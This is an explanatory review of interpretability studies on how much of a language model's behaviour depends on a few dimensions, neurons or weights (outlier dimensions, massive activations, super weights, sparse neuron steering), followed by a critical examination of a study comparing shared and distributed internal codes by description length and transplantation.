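DAS did best overall, most clearly for the position of the answer in Gemma. But neurons were close behind in several rows and did better than DAS in the best layer for the answer letter. Sparse-autoencoder features were no better than neurons overall, although they are meant to provide more meaningful axes. The neurons here are coordinates of the residual stream, which are not strongly privileged, so they are a weak baseline. Their good scores don't show that single neurons are selective, since a mask can select many at once.

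More flexible maps can score even higher, but their scores are harder to interpret. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that in a competition based on the benchmark, methods with nonlinear components located variables substantially better. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, Sutter and colleagues showed in 2025 that this kind of test becomes vacuous if the map is unrestricted, because a good match then no longer supports one hypothesis over another. A rotation is much more restricted, but the results with cross-entropy show that even a single learned direction can exaggerate an effect.

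## Do a few directions carry a behaviour in large language models?

In many language models, setting a handful of numbers to zero makes the model useless. This effect is concentrated but not selective, because almost every task suffers. A few dozen neurons can be enough to switch on a narrower behaviour, such as translating a word into French, but it is harder to show that the behaviour depends on so few.

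### Outlier dimensions

*BERT Busters* (2021) gave an early example from the BERT family, models that learn by filling in missing words. These models normalise each hidden state, then multiply every dimension by a trained scaling factor and add a trained bias. For a few dimensions, the scaling factor and bias are unusually large in every layer. Zeroing both for one such dimension across all 12 layers of RoBERTa, only 24 parameters in total, raised the loss almost fourfold. Disabling one randomly chosen dimension had almost no effect. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) linked these unusual dimensions to how common each word is.

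Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, looked for similar dimensions in the last layer of eight newer models. They counted a dimension as an outlier if its typical activation, over 50,000 passages, was among the most extreme 1% in the layer. Each model had between 4 and 38 outliers out of several thousand dimensions. The researchers measured how often each model predicted the next word correctly with the outliers set to zero, and then with only the outliers kept. The table shows results for six of the models.

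| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy, intact | Outliers removed | Only outliers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 1.3% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 7.4% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 4.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 1.2% |
| Gemma 9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 0.1% |
| OPT 13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 0.0% |

Removing the same number of random dimensions never changed accuracy by more than 0.1%. Zeroing extreme values is a larger disturbance, but size alone doesn't explain the contrast. OPT's four outliers are the most extreme of all, averaging 29 standard deviations above the mean, yet removing them had almost no effect. Their contributions to the output seem to cancel out.

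In most of the models, the outliers make common words more likely. With only its 36 outliers left, Pythia predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages and used just 195 different tokens in total. With only the outliers removed, it used 11,116 different tokens, compared with 7,504 for the full model. For the words they make more likely, the 36 outliers add about as much to the logit as the other 5,084 dimensions together. When a rarer word fits better, the other dimensions can outweigh the outliers.

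Whether such dimensions are selective depends on what the columns in the table of effects represent. They are not very selective when each column is a task, because nearly any task that involves writing needs common words, but they are clearly specialised when the columns separate common words from rare ones.

### Massive activations

A massive activation is a single very large value in one dimension at one token, whereas an outlier dimension is large for most inputs. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a massive activation as one above 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, short inputs produced about 40,000 activations at a middle layer, of which at most four were massive. The largest was over 2,000, while the median was about 0.2. The massive activations always appeared in dimensions 1415 and 2533, at the first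 token and at the first full stop or line break. Neither dimension was among the ten that met an earlier definition of an outlier.

The researchers set the four numbers to zero at the layer where they first appeared and let the rest of the model run normally. Perplexity became infinite, and average accuracy on five question-answering tasks fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. Random guessing would give about 40% on this mix of two- and four-choice questions, so accuracy must have fallen on essentially every task. Zeroing four activations of median size instead did no harm.

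Setting the massive activations to their average values instead of zero gave an accuracy of 68.94%. These activations are nearly the same for every input, so they act as a fixed bias. Mean ablation therefore misses an effect that is very large under zero ablation.

Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated both tests on many more models. These are some of their perplexity scores on Wikipedia text:

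| Model | Intact | Set to zero | Set to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 8.05 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4-14B | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

Replacing the massive activations with their average was harmless in every row, but the damage from setting them to zero ranged from slight to total and differed even between two sizes of Gemma-2. OLMo-2-7B had no massive activations. Owen and colleagues found no clear predictor of which models depend on them.

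Models can also work without massive activations. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) trace how one or two early blocks add the huge values, which persist through the middle layers until late blocks add opposite values that cancel them. They connect this pattern to the usual practice of normalising the hidden state before each block. Changing the normalisation can suppress massive activations without making the model worse at predicting text. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that tokens with massive activations have nearly the same hidden state whatever the input, and that relaxing this consistency in an existing model improved performance on several tasks.

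In *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding*, Jin, Mei and colleagues study unusually large values in the queries and keys, the vectors that determine which tokens each attention head attends to. They report that these values are critical for using knowledge supplied in the prompt. The effect of disturbing them would be selective if the model could still recall facts it learned in training.

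### Super weights

In some models, massive activations come largely from a single trained weight, which Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) call a super weight in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*. A super weight is a parameter, not a direction in the hidden state, but removing it shows how concentrated a model's dependence can be. They set one of Llama-7B's about seven billion weights to zero and tested the model on seven tasks. The last column gives the approximate score from guessing.

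| Task | Intact | Super weight removed | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 73.5% | 0.5% | 0% |
| SciQ (science questions) | 94.6% | 39.4% | 25% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 75.3% | 39.6% | 25% |
| HellaSwag (plausible endings) | 56.9% | 30.7% | 25% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 41.8% | 19.8% | 25% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 78.7% | 59.9% | 50% |
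| WinoGrande (ambiguous references) | 70.0% | 56.1% | 50% |

Removing the super weight lowered the average from 70.1% to 35.1%. Removing the 7,000 largest other weights, some of them larger than the super weight, lowered it only to 69.2%.

Every task lost about two thirds or more of its above-chance accuracy. LAMBADA lost 73 points and WinoGrande only 14, but WinoGrande started only 20 points above chance. Even without adjusting for chance, the selectivity score from earlier is only 0.14 with LAMBADA as the target, because SciQ lost 55 points. The super weight therefore behaves much like the invented bottleneck network and unlike the language neurons in the 46-task study.

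Removing the super weight shrank Llama-7B's massive activation by 75%. When Yu and colleagues removed the weight but restored the activation, average accuracy recovered to 50.1%, so the activation explains a little over 40% of the lost accuracy. The weight must also act in other ways, perhaps by affecting other tokens. Without the weight, the model assigned about twice as much probability to "the" and ten times as much to commas. Removing last-layer outliers has the opposite effect on common words, so these two kinds of extreme number have different functions.

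*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) repeated the removal in five models with published super-weight positions, and perplexity rose enormously in all five. In five other models, it removed the two largest weights from the corresponding type of layer, with no effect. The paper concludes that the phenomenon is not universal, but the second test is weak evidence for this because it chose the weights by size. Yu and colleagues found super weights by looking for spikes in activity, and had already shown that very large weights are often dispensable.

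One of the five apparently unaffected models was Llama-3.2-1B, in which other studies have found a severe bottleneck. Owen and colleagues zeroed its massive activations, and its perplexity rose from 9.07 to 6,249. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traced those activations to dimension 894 of the 2,048 input dimensions of an early MLP block. At the first token of an example text, dimension 894 had a value of 8.8, while every other dimension was below 2 in magnitude. At the remaining tokens, dimension 894 was unremarkable.

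To test whether this dimension was the cause, Mao and colleagues fed the block random numbers. The output contained massive activations when they moved the largest number into position 894, but not when they moved it into position 0 or 1742.

They also calculated which of the block's 8,192 inner units would drive the output if one input dimension became extremely large. As before, they converted the entropy of the squared contributions into an effective number of units. For dimension 894, a single unit accounts for 99.98% of the total, so the effective number is 1.002, compared with about 450 for an input dimension with average concentration. This concentration is extreme, but it describes how the model produces a nearly constant bias rather than how it performs a task.

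A large effect on performance doesn't make a weight useful for teaching the model something new either. Subramanian and colleagues trained OLMo-1B on school science questions, changing only the supposed super weights. Accuracy fell from 61% to about 25%, no better than guessing, whether they trained 100 weights or 8,192. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same layers raised accuracy to 64%, although they ran this comparison only once.

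### Switching on a task with 64 neurons

The evidence so far concerns numbers that a model needs for almost everything. Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, looked for neurons related to particular tasks by adding activity instead of removing it. Their method, DSI, looks for a small set of neurons that makes a model perform a task it hasn't been told to do. For example, the model should answer "Quito" when given only "Ecuador".

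The neurons are single numbers in the outputs of attention heads, and the three models have between about 70,000 and 147,000 of them. The researchers first compare each neuron's average activity on prompts with ten worked examples and on prompts with none. They multiply this difference by a gradient to estimate how much adjusting the neuron would help, and keep the neurons with the highest estimates. An optimiser then repeatedly changes which neurons to adjust and how strongly.

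The repetition matters because neurons interact. Suppose a network squares its input by making two copies of it and multiplying them. With an input of 3, adding 1 before the copying raises the output from 9 to 16, a gain of 7. Adding 1 to just one copy raises it from 9 to 12, a gain of 3. Doing both gives 5 × 4 = 20, a gain of 11, although the separate gains add up to only 10. Estimating the second effect after making the first change accounts for the difference, because the second gain is then 4 instead of 3.

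The same problem appeared in real models. In Llama 3.2, Ernst and colleagues examined the 16 neurons with the highest estimated benefit for English-to-French translation. Some made the right answer less likely, and a neuron's effect didn't grow in proportion to its adjustment. Pairs of neurons often worked best when each was adjusted by a different amount. A global direction that scales all neurons together can't adjust them separately.

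The researchers tested 12 tasks on words they had not used in the search. In six, the answer is already in the prompt, such as picking the fruit from a list. In the other six, the model has to produce a new answer, such as a capital city. The main comparison is with a function vector, a single direction computed from the average outputs of important attention heads and added to the whole residual stream. Each cell gives percent accuracy, first for tasks that need a new answer and then for tasks with the answer in the prompt. The researchers didn't test function vectors on Gemma because of its extra normalisation layer.

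| Intervention | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 / 28 | 4 / 3 | 1 / 12 |
| Function vector at its best layer | 57 / 63 | 33 / 43 | not tested |
| 64 neurons, no refinement | 66 / 73 | 53 / 65 | 72 / 74 |
| 64 neurons, refined | 89 / 98 | 87 / 98 | 86 / 96 |
| 2,560 to 4,096 neurons, refined | 90 / 99 | 89 / 99 | 89 / 99 |

Adjusting 64 neurons, fewer than 0.1% of those available, worked almost as well as adjusting thousands. For many tasks, between 4 and 32 were enough. These neurons were spread over many heads and layers, and restricting the search to one layer lowered accuracy considerably when the set was small.

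This shows that a few neurons can switch a task on, not that the model performs the task with only those neurons. Ernst and colleagues did not test whether the model could still follow worked examples with the chosen neurons removed. The comparison with function vectors is also confounded, because DSI optimises its intervention while a function vector is an average. The 64 neurons already outperformed function vectors before refinement, but much of their advantage came afterwards.

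The selected neurons may not be natural units, because the axes of an attention head's output, like those of the residual stream, are largely arbitrary. The small sets are therefore stronger evidence that a few adjustments are enough than that these particular coordinates have a special role.

In a second experiment, Ernst and colleagues used DSI to make Gemma-2 9B include a given concept in ordinary written answers, with a set of 256 neurons for each concept. Among the 150 concepts for which this worked well, 81 neurons appeared in more than 80% of the sets, so on average these general neurons made up at least a quarter of each set. The rest of the overlap reflected similarity in meaning. Grouping concepts by shared neurons produced 26 clusters, most of them coherent, such as personal struggles or scientific measurement. The set found for a concept therefore contained both general and more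 specific neurons.

### Circuits of features and circuits of neurons

A circuit is a set of components that together reproduce a behaviour. Researchers usually test it in two ways. To test faithfulness, they ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the behaviour remains, which shows whether the circuit is enough on its own. To test completeness, they ablate the circuit and check whether the model still produces the behaviour.

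*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) built circuits from sparse-autoencoder features for subject-verb agreement tasks, and applied the same search to neurons for comparison. If the network uses superposition, describing a behaviour might take fewer features than neurons. Human raters found the features significantly easier to interpret than neurons, and features in the circuits easier than randomly chosen ones.

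Comparing the sizes of the two kinds of circuit is harder, because an autoencoder never reproduces a hidden state exactly. The hidden state is the sum of the active features and a remainder:

hidden state = sum of features + error

Researchers include the error as an extra element in the circuit so that the model runs as before. The error counts as one element but is a vector with as many numbers as the hidden state, so a circuit with a few features and one error term may contain far more information than its number of elements suggests.

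A small error can also determine the behaviour. Suppose two features reconstruct the hidden state (2, 1, 5) as (2, 0, 5), leaving an error of (0, 1, 0), which is only 1/30 of the squared length. If the next layer uses the second number to choose between "is" and "are", that choice depends entirely on the error.

*Sparse Feature Circuits* therefore also measured faithfulness with the error terms removed. *RelP* (2025) used the same autoencoders for the small model Pythia-70M, with a different method of estimating effects, and confirmed that the result depends on where the errors are. Removing the error terms for the residual stream severely disrupted performance, while removing those for attention and MLP blocks did less harm. The features that the autoencoders had learned for the residual stream evidently did not capture much of what the model needed for agreement.

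The supposed advantage of features over neurons has also shrunk. According to Ernst and colleagues, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found that for some behaviours previously described with sparse autoencoders, circuits of MLP neurons can be about as small as circuits of features. Neurons have no error term, since together they make up the block's activity exactly. Their axes are also privileged, unlike those of the residual stream. Earlier comparisons may have favoured features partly because of which neurons the researchers counted.

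### Breadth, scores and axes

Broader behaviours tend to need interventions on more neurons. DSI could often elicit a one-word answer with 4 to 32 neurons. Getting Gemma-2 to write fluently about a concept while following instructions took about 1,024 neurons for full performance, and smaller sets did somewhat worse. The two experiments used different models and scores, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but an open-ended answer involves many more decisions than a single word. Very broad measures, such as perplexity on ordinary text, are also sensitive to any part of the network that all those decisions share, which is why they reveal bottlenecks such as the super weight so dramatically.

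The same bottleneck can look total or partial depending on the score used. When Subramanian and colleagues removed two super weights from OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, but accuracy on four-choice science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%, so the model kept about three quarters of its advantage over guessing. It could often still rank the right answer above three wrong ones even though it could no longer predict text.

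Finally, the number of dimensions that carry a behaviour depends on the axes used to count them. A conventional steering vector for a concept is one direction, but it changes all 3,584 coordinates of Gemma-2 9B's residual stream. Ernst and colleagues obtained similar steering performance with recent steering-vector methods and by adjusting about 1,024 neurons separately. A count of directions or neurons therefore reflects the intervention as much as the model.

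## How do shared, local, mixture and distributed interfaces compare?

Ma and colleagues fitted all four interfaces to the same hidden states, and the Shared interface did best in both of the language models they studied in detail. It predicted the models' later responses about as well as the other three did, with a shorter description. Its lead over Local is better supported than its lead over Distributed, which may come largely from a penalty for complexity. All four interfaces may have predicted the responses rather poorly.

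### Saving the hidden state before choosing an operation

In the method Ma and colleagues call forked futures, a language model reads a text, such as a short program that sets several variables, and the researchers save the model's hidden state at one layer and one token. They choose an operation, such as copying one variable into another, only after saving the state. They add it to the text and record the probability the model gives every token in its vocabulary. Then they return to the saved state and try other operations. The responses to all the operations together define what the state holds, so two hidden states count as equivalent if they lead to nearly the same responses to every operation.

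The researchers saved the model's hidden state before it read "copy *y* into *x*". If they had saved it afterward, the state might have contained the name of the operation or even the answer, and a code could then have predicted the response without holding the variables in a reusable form.

Another shortcut is to store only the current answer, and some pairs of texts guard against this. For example, *x* might be 4 in both programs while *y* differs, so the answers differ only after the model copies *y* into *x*. Other texts describe the same state in different words, and a good code should treat them alike. Ma and colleagues also replaced names with random symbols, which reduced the accuracy of wording-based classifiers from about 76–88% to 25–34%.

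The texts fall into three families, which describe relations between objects, the states of programs, or the premises of proofs. Each family has 16 operations for fitting the codes and four that the researchers held back for the test. There are 10,600 texts for fitting, 2,280 for choosing settings and 3,020 for testing.

Whether two states are equivalent depends on this list of operations. If they would differ only when the model had to translate them into French, and the list doesn't include translation, the method treats them as the same. Ma and colleagues accept this limit and note that adding operations can distinguish between states that previously looked equivalent.

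### Four codes for one frozen model

Each interface has an encoder, which compresses the hidden state into a code, and a reconstructor, which turns the code back into an approximate hidden state. The codes have a rank of 64, so an operation acts on 64 numbers. The interfaces differ in how many components they have and in how the operation affects them.

| Interface | Components | Gates | Arrangement |
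|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 1 | 0 | One code for every operation, which affects only how the code is read |
| Local | 6 | 0 | A separate encoder and reconstructor for each type of operation |
| Mixture | 4 | 4 | Shared and private codes, weighted by gates that depend on the operation |
| Distributed | 16 | 16 | Several components that hold the information jointly, with no central code |

The researchers fit all four kinds of code to the saved states of each language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3-8B, without changing the models' weights. By contrast, Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues (2021), in *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace*, designed the networks themselves to share information. In those networks, specialist modules compete to write to a small memory, which then broadcasts its contents to every module.

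Both studies draw on global workspace theory, the idea that specialised processes in the brain communicate through a common channel of limited capacity. But a good Shared code for Qwen shows only that an outside encoder can compress the information the operations need. Ma and colleagues warn that this is sometimes possible even if the model reads that information from several separate places.

### Scoring the codes

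The researchers score each interface on distortion and on description length. Distortion measures how much the responses change when the reconstructed hidden state replaces the original. For one operation, let P be the response from the original state, Q the response from the reconstruction, and M the average of the two. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is 0 if the responses are identical and reaches its maximum, ln 2 or 0.693, if they have no token in common. These figures are in nats, units of information based on natural logarithms. The distortion is the average over operations.

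*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) explains description length with an example in which Alice and Bob have the same inputs, but only Alice has the labels. She wants to send them to Bob using as little information as possible. If both have a model that gives the right label a probability *p*, sending the label takes −ln *p* nats, so better predictions mean fewer nats. However, Bob doesn't have Alice's trained model.

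A *prequential code* solves this problem by sending the labels in blocks. Alice sends the first block without a trained model. Alice and Bob then train identical models on that block, use them to encode the second block, retrain on both blocks, and so on. Alice never sends the parameters, because Bob can reproduce them.

The total code length depends on both how quickly the model learns and how well it predicts at the end. The table shows the probability that each of two invented models assigns to the right label, with one label sent per block.

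| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.82 nats |
| Slow learner | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 2.92 nats |

The two models are equally good by the fourth block, but the slow learner's description is 60% longer. Voita and Titov (2020) report a real example in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. They trained classifiers on the lowest layer of ELMo, an early language model, to predict either each word's part of speech or a tag assigned to that word at random. Accuracy was 93.7% for the real tags and 96.3% for the random ones, because the classifier could memorise which tag belonged to which word. But the prequential code was 173,000 bits long for the real tags and 302,000 for the random ones. Judged by accuracy alone, the layer would have seemed to represent the random tags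 at least as well as the real ones.

Ma and colleagues divide their data into 20 blocks. They encode whole response distributions instead of single labels, so the cost of each one is the average of −ln *q* over its tokens, where *q* is the predicted probability. They also add explicit charges for complexity:

description length = cost of predictions + cost of parameters + 0.02 × rank + 0.05 × gates

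The winner is the interface with the shortest description among those whose distortion stays within a set limit for every task family.

### Results for Qwen and Llama

The table gives the results for operations that the researchers held back during fitting. Lower is better for the description length and both distortions.

| Model and interface | Description length | Mean distortion | Distortion, worst family | Parameters |
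|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Shared | 1.292 | 0.341 | 0.358 | 98,000 |
| Qwen, Local | 1.508 | 0.343 | 0.361 | 98,000 |
| Qwen, Mixture | 1.672 | 0.349 | 0.367 | 103,000 |
| Qwen, Distributed | 1.981 | 0.352 | 0.371 | 2.5 million |
| Llama, Shared | 1.187 | 0.328 | 0.344 | 262,000 |
| Llama, Local | 1.481 | 0.331 | 0.349 | 262,000 |
| Llama, Mixture | 1.594 | 0.336 | 0.358 | 270,000 |
| Llama, Distributed | 1.863 | 0.339 | 0.362 | 8.4 million |

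Mean distortion differs by at most 0.011 among the interfaces within each model, so the case for Shared depends on description length. Its lead over Local, the runner-up, is 0.216 nats for Qwen (95% confidence interval 0.161 to 0.278) and 0.294 for Llama (0.208 to 0.391). The intervals come from resampling only three task families, so they are weak evidence about other kinds of task. Shared also beat the alternatives in a less detailed test of other models, including Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Its lead in Qwen stayed between 0.184 and 0.238 when the researchers changed how they summarised the responses, for instance by keeping only the 100 most likely tokens.

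### Do the complexity charges decide the winner?

Some of the differences in description length come from the gates, which add 0.05 each. Mixture's four gates add 0.2, and Distributed's 16 gates add 0.8. The table subtracts these amounts from each interface's gap to Shared.

| Interface | Qwen: gap to Shared | Qwen: gap without gate charge | Llama: gap to Shared | Llama: gap without gate charge |
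|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.294 | 0.294 |
| Mixture | 0.380 | 0.180 | 0.407 | 0.207 |
| Distributed | 0.689 | −0.111 | 0.676 | −0.124 |

If the description lengths are calculated as stated, the distributed interface loses only because the calculation includes its gates. Without that term, it would have the shortest description in both models, even though it has the most parameters.

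However, the charges can't be in the same units as the scores, so some conversion is missing. At 0.02 per unit of rank, the charge for a code of rank 64 would be 1.28 nats, which is more than Llama's Shared score of 1.187. In Qwen, that charge would leave only 0.012 nats for the predictions and parameters. All four interfaces have the same rank, so the charge cancels out when they are compared.

The formula for the description length of the predictions may explain this. It sums over thousands of responses, which would normally give thousands of nats, so scores near 1 must be averages. If Ma and colleagues added the penalties before averaging, the gates would add almost nothing per response, and Distributed's longer description would have to come from its predictions and parameters. If they scaled the penalties differently, the gates might explain much of the gap or little of it. The lead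 over Distributed is therefore hard to interpret until the units are clear.

A different problem is that the parameter charge counts complexity twice. A complicated model already lengthens an ordinary prequential code by predicting the early blocks badly. Blier and Ollivier interpret this extra length as the information that the trained parameters hold about the data.

The size of a parameter penalty also depends heavily on how the parameters are encoded. Blier and Ollivier calculate that storing a million parameters at the usual 32 bits each takes about 200 times as much information as sending the labels of a standard image dataset without a model. Ma and colleagues use a method that needs fewer bits and assumes the parameters follow a bell curve. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) points out that this kind of assumption in effect determines which models the score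 favours.

Ma and colleagues warn that Shared could win spuriously if the charges for Local or Mixture are too high, and they recommend varying the charges to see whether the ranking changes.

### The comparison with Local

Local has no gates, so the gate charge can't explain why it lost. The table lists 98,000 parameters for both Local and Shared. That matches a single linear map from Qwen's 1,536 numbers to a code of 64, which has 98,304 weights, but six such maps would have about 590,000. Ma and colleagues say they adjusted internal widths to match parameter counts, but six linear encoders could fit within 98,000 only if each passed its information through about ten numbers. So either Local's codes were much narrower than Shared's, or Local had more parameters than the table lists. Either would put it at a disadvantage.

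Each of Local's codes also learns from less data, roughly a sixth of the responses if it handles a single type of operation, whereas the Shared code learns from all of them. Blier and Ollivier show that a slow start can affect the total code length for a long time. One of their image classifiers predicted labels better than chance after 1,000 examples, but its total code length didn't fall below that of guessing until 5,000.

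Which interface gives the shortest total code can therefore change with the amount of data. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) divides total code length into a fixed amount for learning the model and an amount for each example. Suppose a Shared code takes 500 nats to learn and 1.20 per response, while Local codes take 3,000 nats to learn and 1.00 per response. With 10,000 responses, Shared is shorter, averaging 1.25 nats per response compared with 1.30 for Local. With 20,000, Local is shorter, averaging 1.15 compared with 1.23 for Shared.

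Marty and colleagues tested this account on networks that could classify images of digits by shape, colour or a small watermark. The amount of data at which the networks switched from one feature to another correlated at 0.976 with the amount the theory predicted. Similarly, *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (2020) reports that description length favoured the lowest layer of ELMo on small datasets but not larger ones.

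Local would eventually have to predict better to overtake Shared in this way, and there is little sign of that. Its mean distortion is slightly higher than Shared's in both models. The difference grows when the researchers fit the codes to two task families and test them on the third. Mean distortion is then 0.387 for Shared and 0.429 for Local, and Shared has lower distortion whichever family they leave out. This is some of the best evidence for a shared code, because distortion doesn't include a penalty for complexity.

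Description length shows a different pattern. The table gives Shared's lead over Local in four increasingly difficult tests.

| Test | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Operations used in fitting | 0.209 | 0.279 |
| New operations | 0.216 | 0.294 |
| New combinations of operations | 0.221 | 0.284 |
| New task family | 0.184 | 0.271 |

Local's disadvantage in description length hardly changes on unfamiliar tasks, and it is smallest for the new task family, where Local's distortion is furthest behind. If Local's descriptions were longer because its codes fail to reuse what other operations have learned, the gap should grow on these tasks. A fixed penalty in the scoring would produce a nearly constant gap, so the lead over Local may be partly an effect of the scoring, even though Local has no gates.

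A Shared code could also contain separate parts for different operations. Sixty-four numbers can hold six private codes of ten numbers each. This code would count as Shared because it serves every operation, but damaging one part would harm only one type of operation. So if Shared performs best, that doesn't show that the operations rely on the same directions.

### Testing the method on transformers with known routing

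To check whether their method tends to favour the Shared type, Ma and colleagues trained small six-layer transformers with known internal routing and hidden states of 256 numbers. In the Shared type, all information passed through one bottleneck. The Local type had separate workspaces, the Mixture type switched between shared and separate routes, and the Distributed type spread information over many components. The researchers then tested whether the method could identify the type of 16 such models from their hidden states and responses alone.

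| True type | Called Shared | Called Local | Called Mixture | Called Distributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Local | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Mixture | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Distributed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

It identified 14 of the 16 correctly, whereas always answering "Shared" would have been right four times. It identified all four Distributed transformers, so the gate charge, whatever its real size, does not prevent Distributed from being selected.

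The method wrongly classified one of the 12 non-Shared transformers as Shared, an error rate of 8.3%. Ma and colleagues had set a target of less than 5%, which they report as only partly met. With so few models, the exact 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 0.2% to 38%. The test was too small to show that the method meets its target, because even no errors would have been compatible with a true error rate of 26%.

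Both errors involved Local transformers, and Local is the runner-up in Qwen and Llama. The more relevant error for these models may be that the method mistook one of the four Local transformers for Shared, though four cases are far too few to estimate an error rate. Ma and colleagues add that small transformers built with clean routes are probably easier to classify than a large language model, which may combine several arrangements. They therefore describe Shared as the best of the options tested, not as the model's true structure.

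### How accurate is a distortion of 0.34?

The four interfaces have nearly equal mean distortions, from 0.328 to 0.352, but they could all be poor. If these values are in nats, like the description lengths, they are about half of the maximum of 0.693.

To get a sense of the size of the error, suppose the original hidden state leads the model to split its probability equally between "yes" and "true", while the reconstructed state leads to an equal split between "yes" and "no". The two responses share half their probability, so their divergence is half of ln 2, or 0.347, which is close to the average for all four interfaces. Real responses differ across many tokens, so a typical error may not look like this, but it is not small. If the reported values are in bits, the maximum is 1 and the distortion is about a third of it.

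To judge how much the four interfaces captured, one would need to know the distortion of an uninformative code, such as one that returns the average hidden state for every text. The interfaces would have captured very little if that code scored 0.36, and a good deal if it scored 0.65. Codes can do worse than 0.34, since Local reached 0.448 on proofs after fitting on the other two families. But the statistical tests of equal fidelity compare the interfaces only with one another, so they don't show how much any of them captured.

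The figures for individual families also disagree. In the main results, Shared's distortion for the worst family in Qwen is 0.358, but a supplementary chart shows an average of about 0.395 for proofs.

### Moving a code from one text to another

Transplantation also tests the codes, but without a penalty for complexity. The researchers take the code from one text, the donor, and insert it into the hidden state for another, the base, leaving the rest of that state unchanged. Suppose a cup is to the left of a plate in the base text, and a lamp is to the right of a book in the donor text. After a successful transplant, the model's output should put the cup to the right of the plate, without changing other facts from the base text or mentioning lamps.

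Three scores measure these requirements. Target correctness is the share of transplants that produce the intended change. Locality is the share of other facts in the base text that stay the same. Copy preservation is 1 minus the rate at which unnecessary content from the donor appears. The composite is the average of the three. The last column of the table is a calculation added for comparison, showing what a transplant would score if it did nothing, assuming the base text never already gives the donor's answer.

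| Score | Shared | Local | Mixture | Distributed | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target correctness | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Locality | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 1 |
| Copy preservation | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 1 |
| Composite | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.67 |

Doing nothing gets a composite score of 0.67, nearly as high as Local and higher than Mixture or Distributed, so the composite is a poor measure of success. The separate scores are more informative, and Shared leads on all three. The reported composites are about 0.01 lower than the averages of the reported scores. Ma and colleagues attribute this to rounding, but rounding can't fully explain the gap for Distributed, whose unrounded scores must average at least 0.468.

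Shared had a composite score of 0.88 with donors from the same task family, 0.78 with donors from another family and 0.53 with random donors, which did more harm than good on this scale. It scored higher than the other interfaces with each kind of donor. Elsewhere in the paper, Ma and colleagues describe transfer between families as close to random, which doesn't fit a score of 0.78.

These scores make the high distortion less worrying, because a code that had lost most of the relevant information could hardly produce the intended change 91% of the time. The two tests may give different results because distortion measures how well the code reproduces the whole response, including the probabilities of words that don't matter to the task, whereas a transplant changes one part of an otherwise intact hidden state. The codes may therefore keep most of the information the tasks need and lose much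 of the rest.

Shared's lead in locality may partly reflect how the researchers fitted the codes. They fitted the Shared code to every operation, so it had to keep facts any operation might need. A Local code had to keep only what its own type of operation needs, so inserting it could more easily disturb other facts. As with the learned directions in GPT-2, a successful transplant shows that a code can control later answers, but not that the model normally uses it to produce them.

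## How many dimensions of the shared interface carry its effect?

Nobody can tell yet how many dimensions carry the effect. Ma and colleagues report that seven of the Shared code's 64 dimensions pass a test of statistical significance, but the effect may not be concentrated in those seven. If the average they report covers all 64 dimensions, the top seven have at most 16% of the total effect, not much more than the 11% they would have if every dimension were equally strong.

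### The test of single dimensions

Ma and colleagues measured the effect of each dimension of the Shared code and compared the results with random directions.

| | Average effect | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions of the Shared code | 1.981 | 2.904 (dimension 42) |
| Random directions | 0.083 | 0.217 |

The ratio of the two averages is 23.9. Ma and colleagues call this a test of selectivity, but it compares the code with random directions rather than comparing tasks with each other. A dimension that affected every operation equally could therefore pass the test, as the single important direction in the bottleneck network would.

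They report these effects only for the Shared code. Even if seven dimensions carried nearly all of its effect, we would not know whether the effects of the Local, Mixture and Distributed codes are less concentrated.

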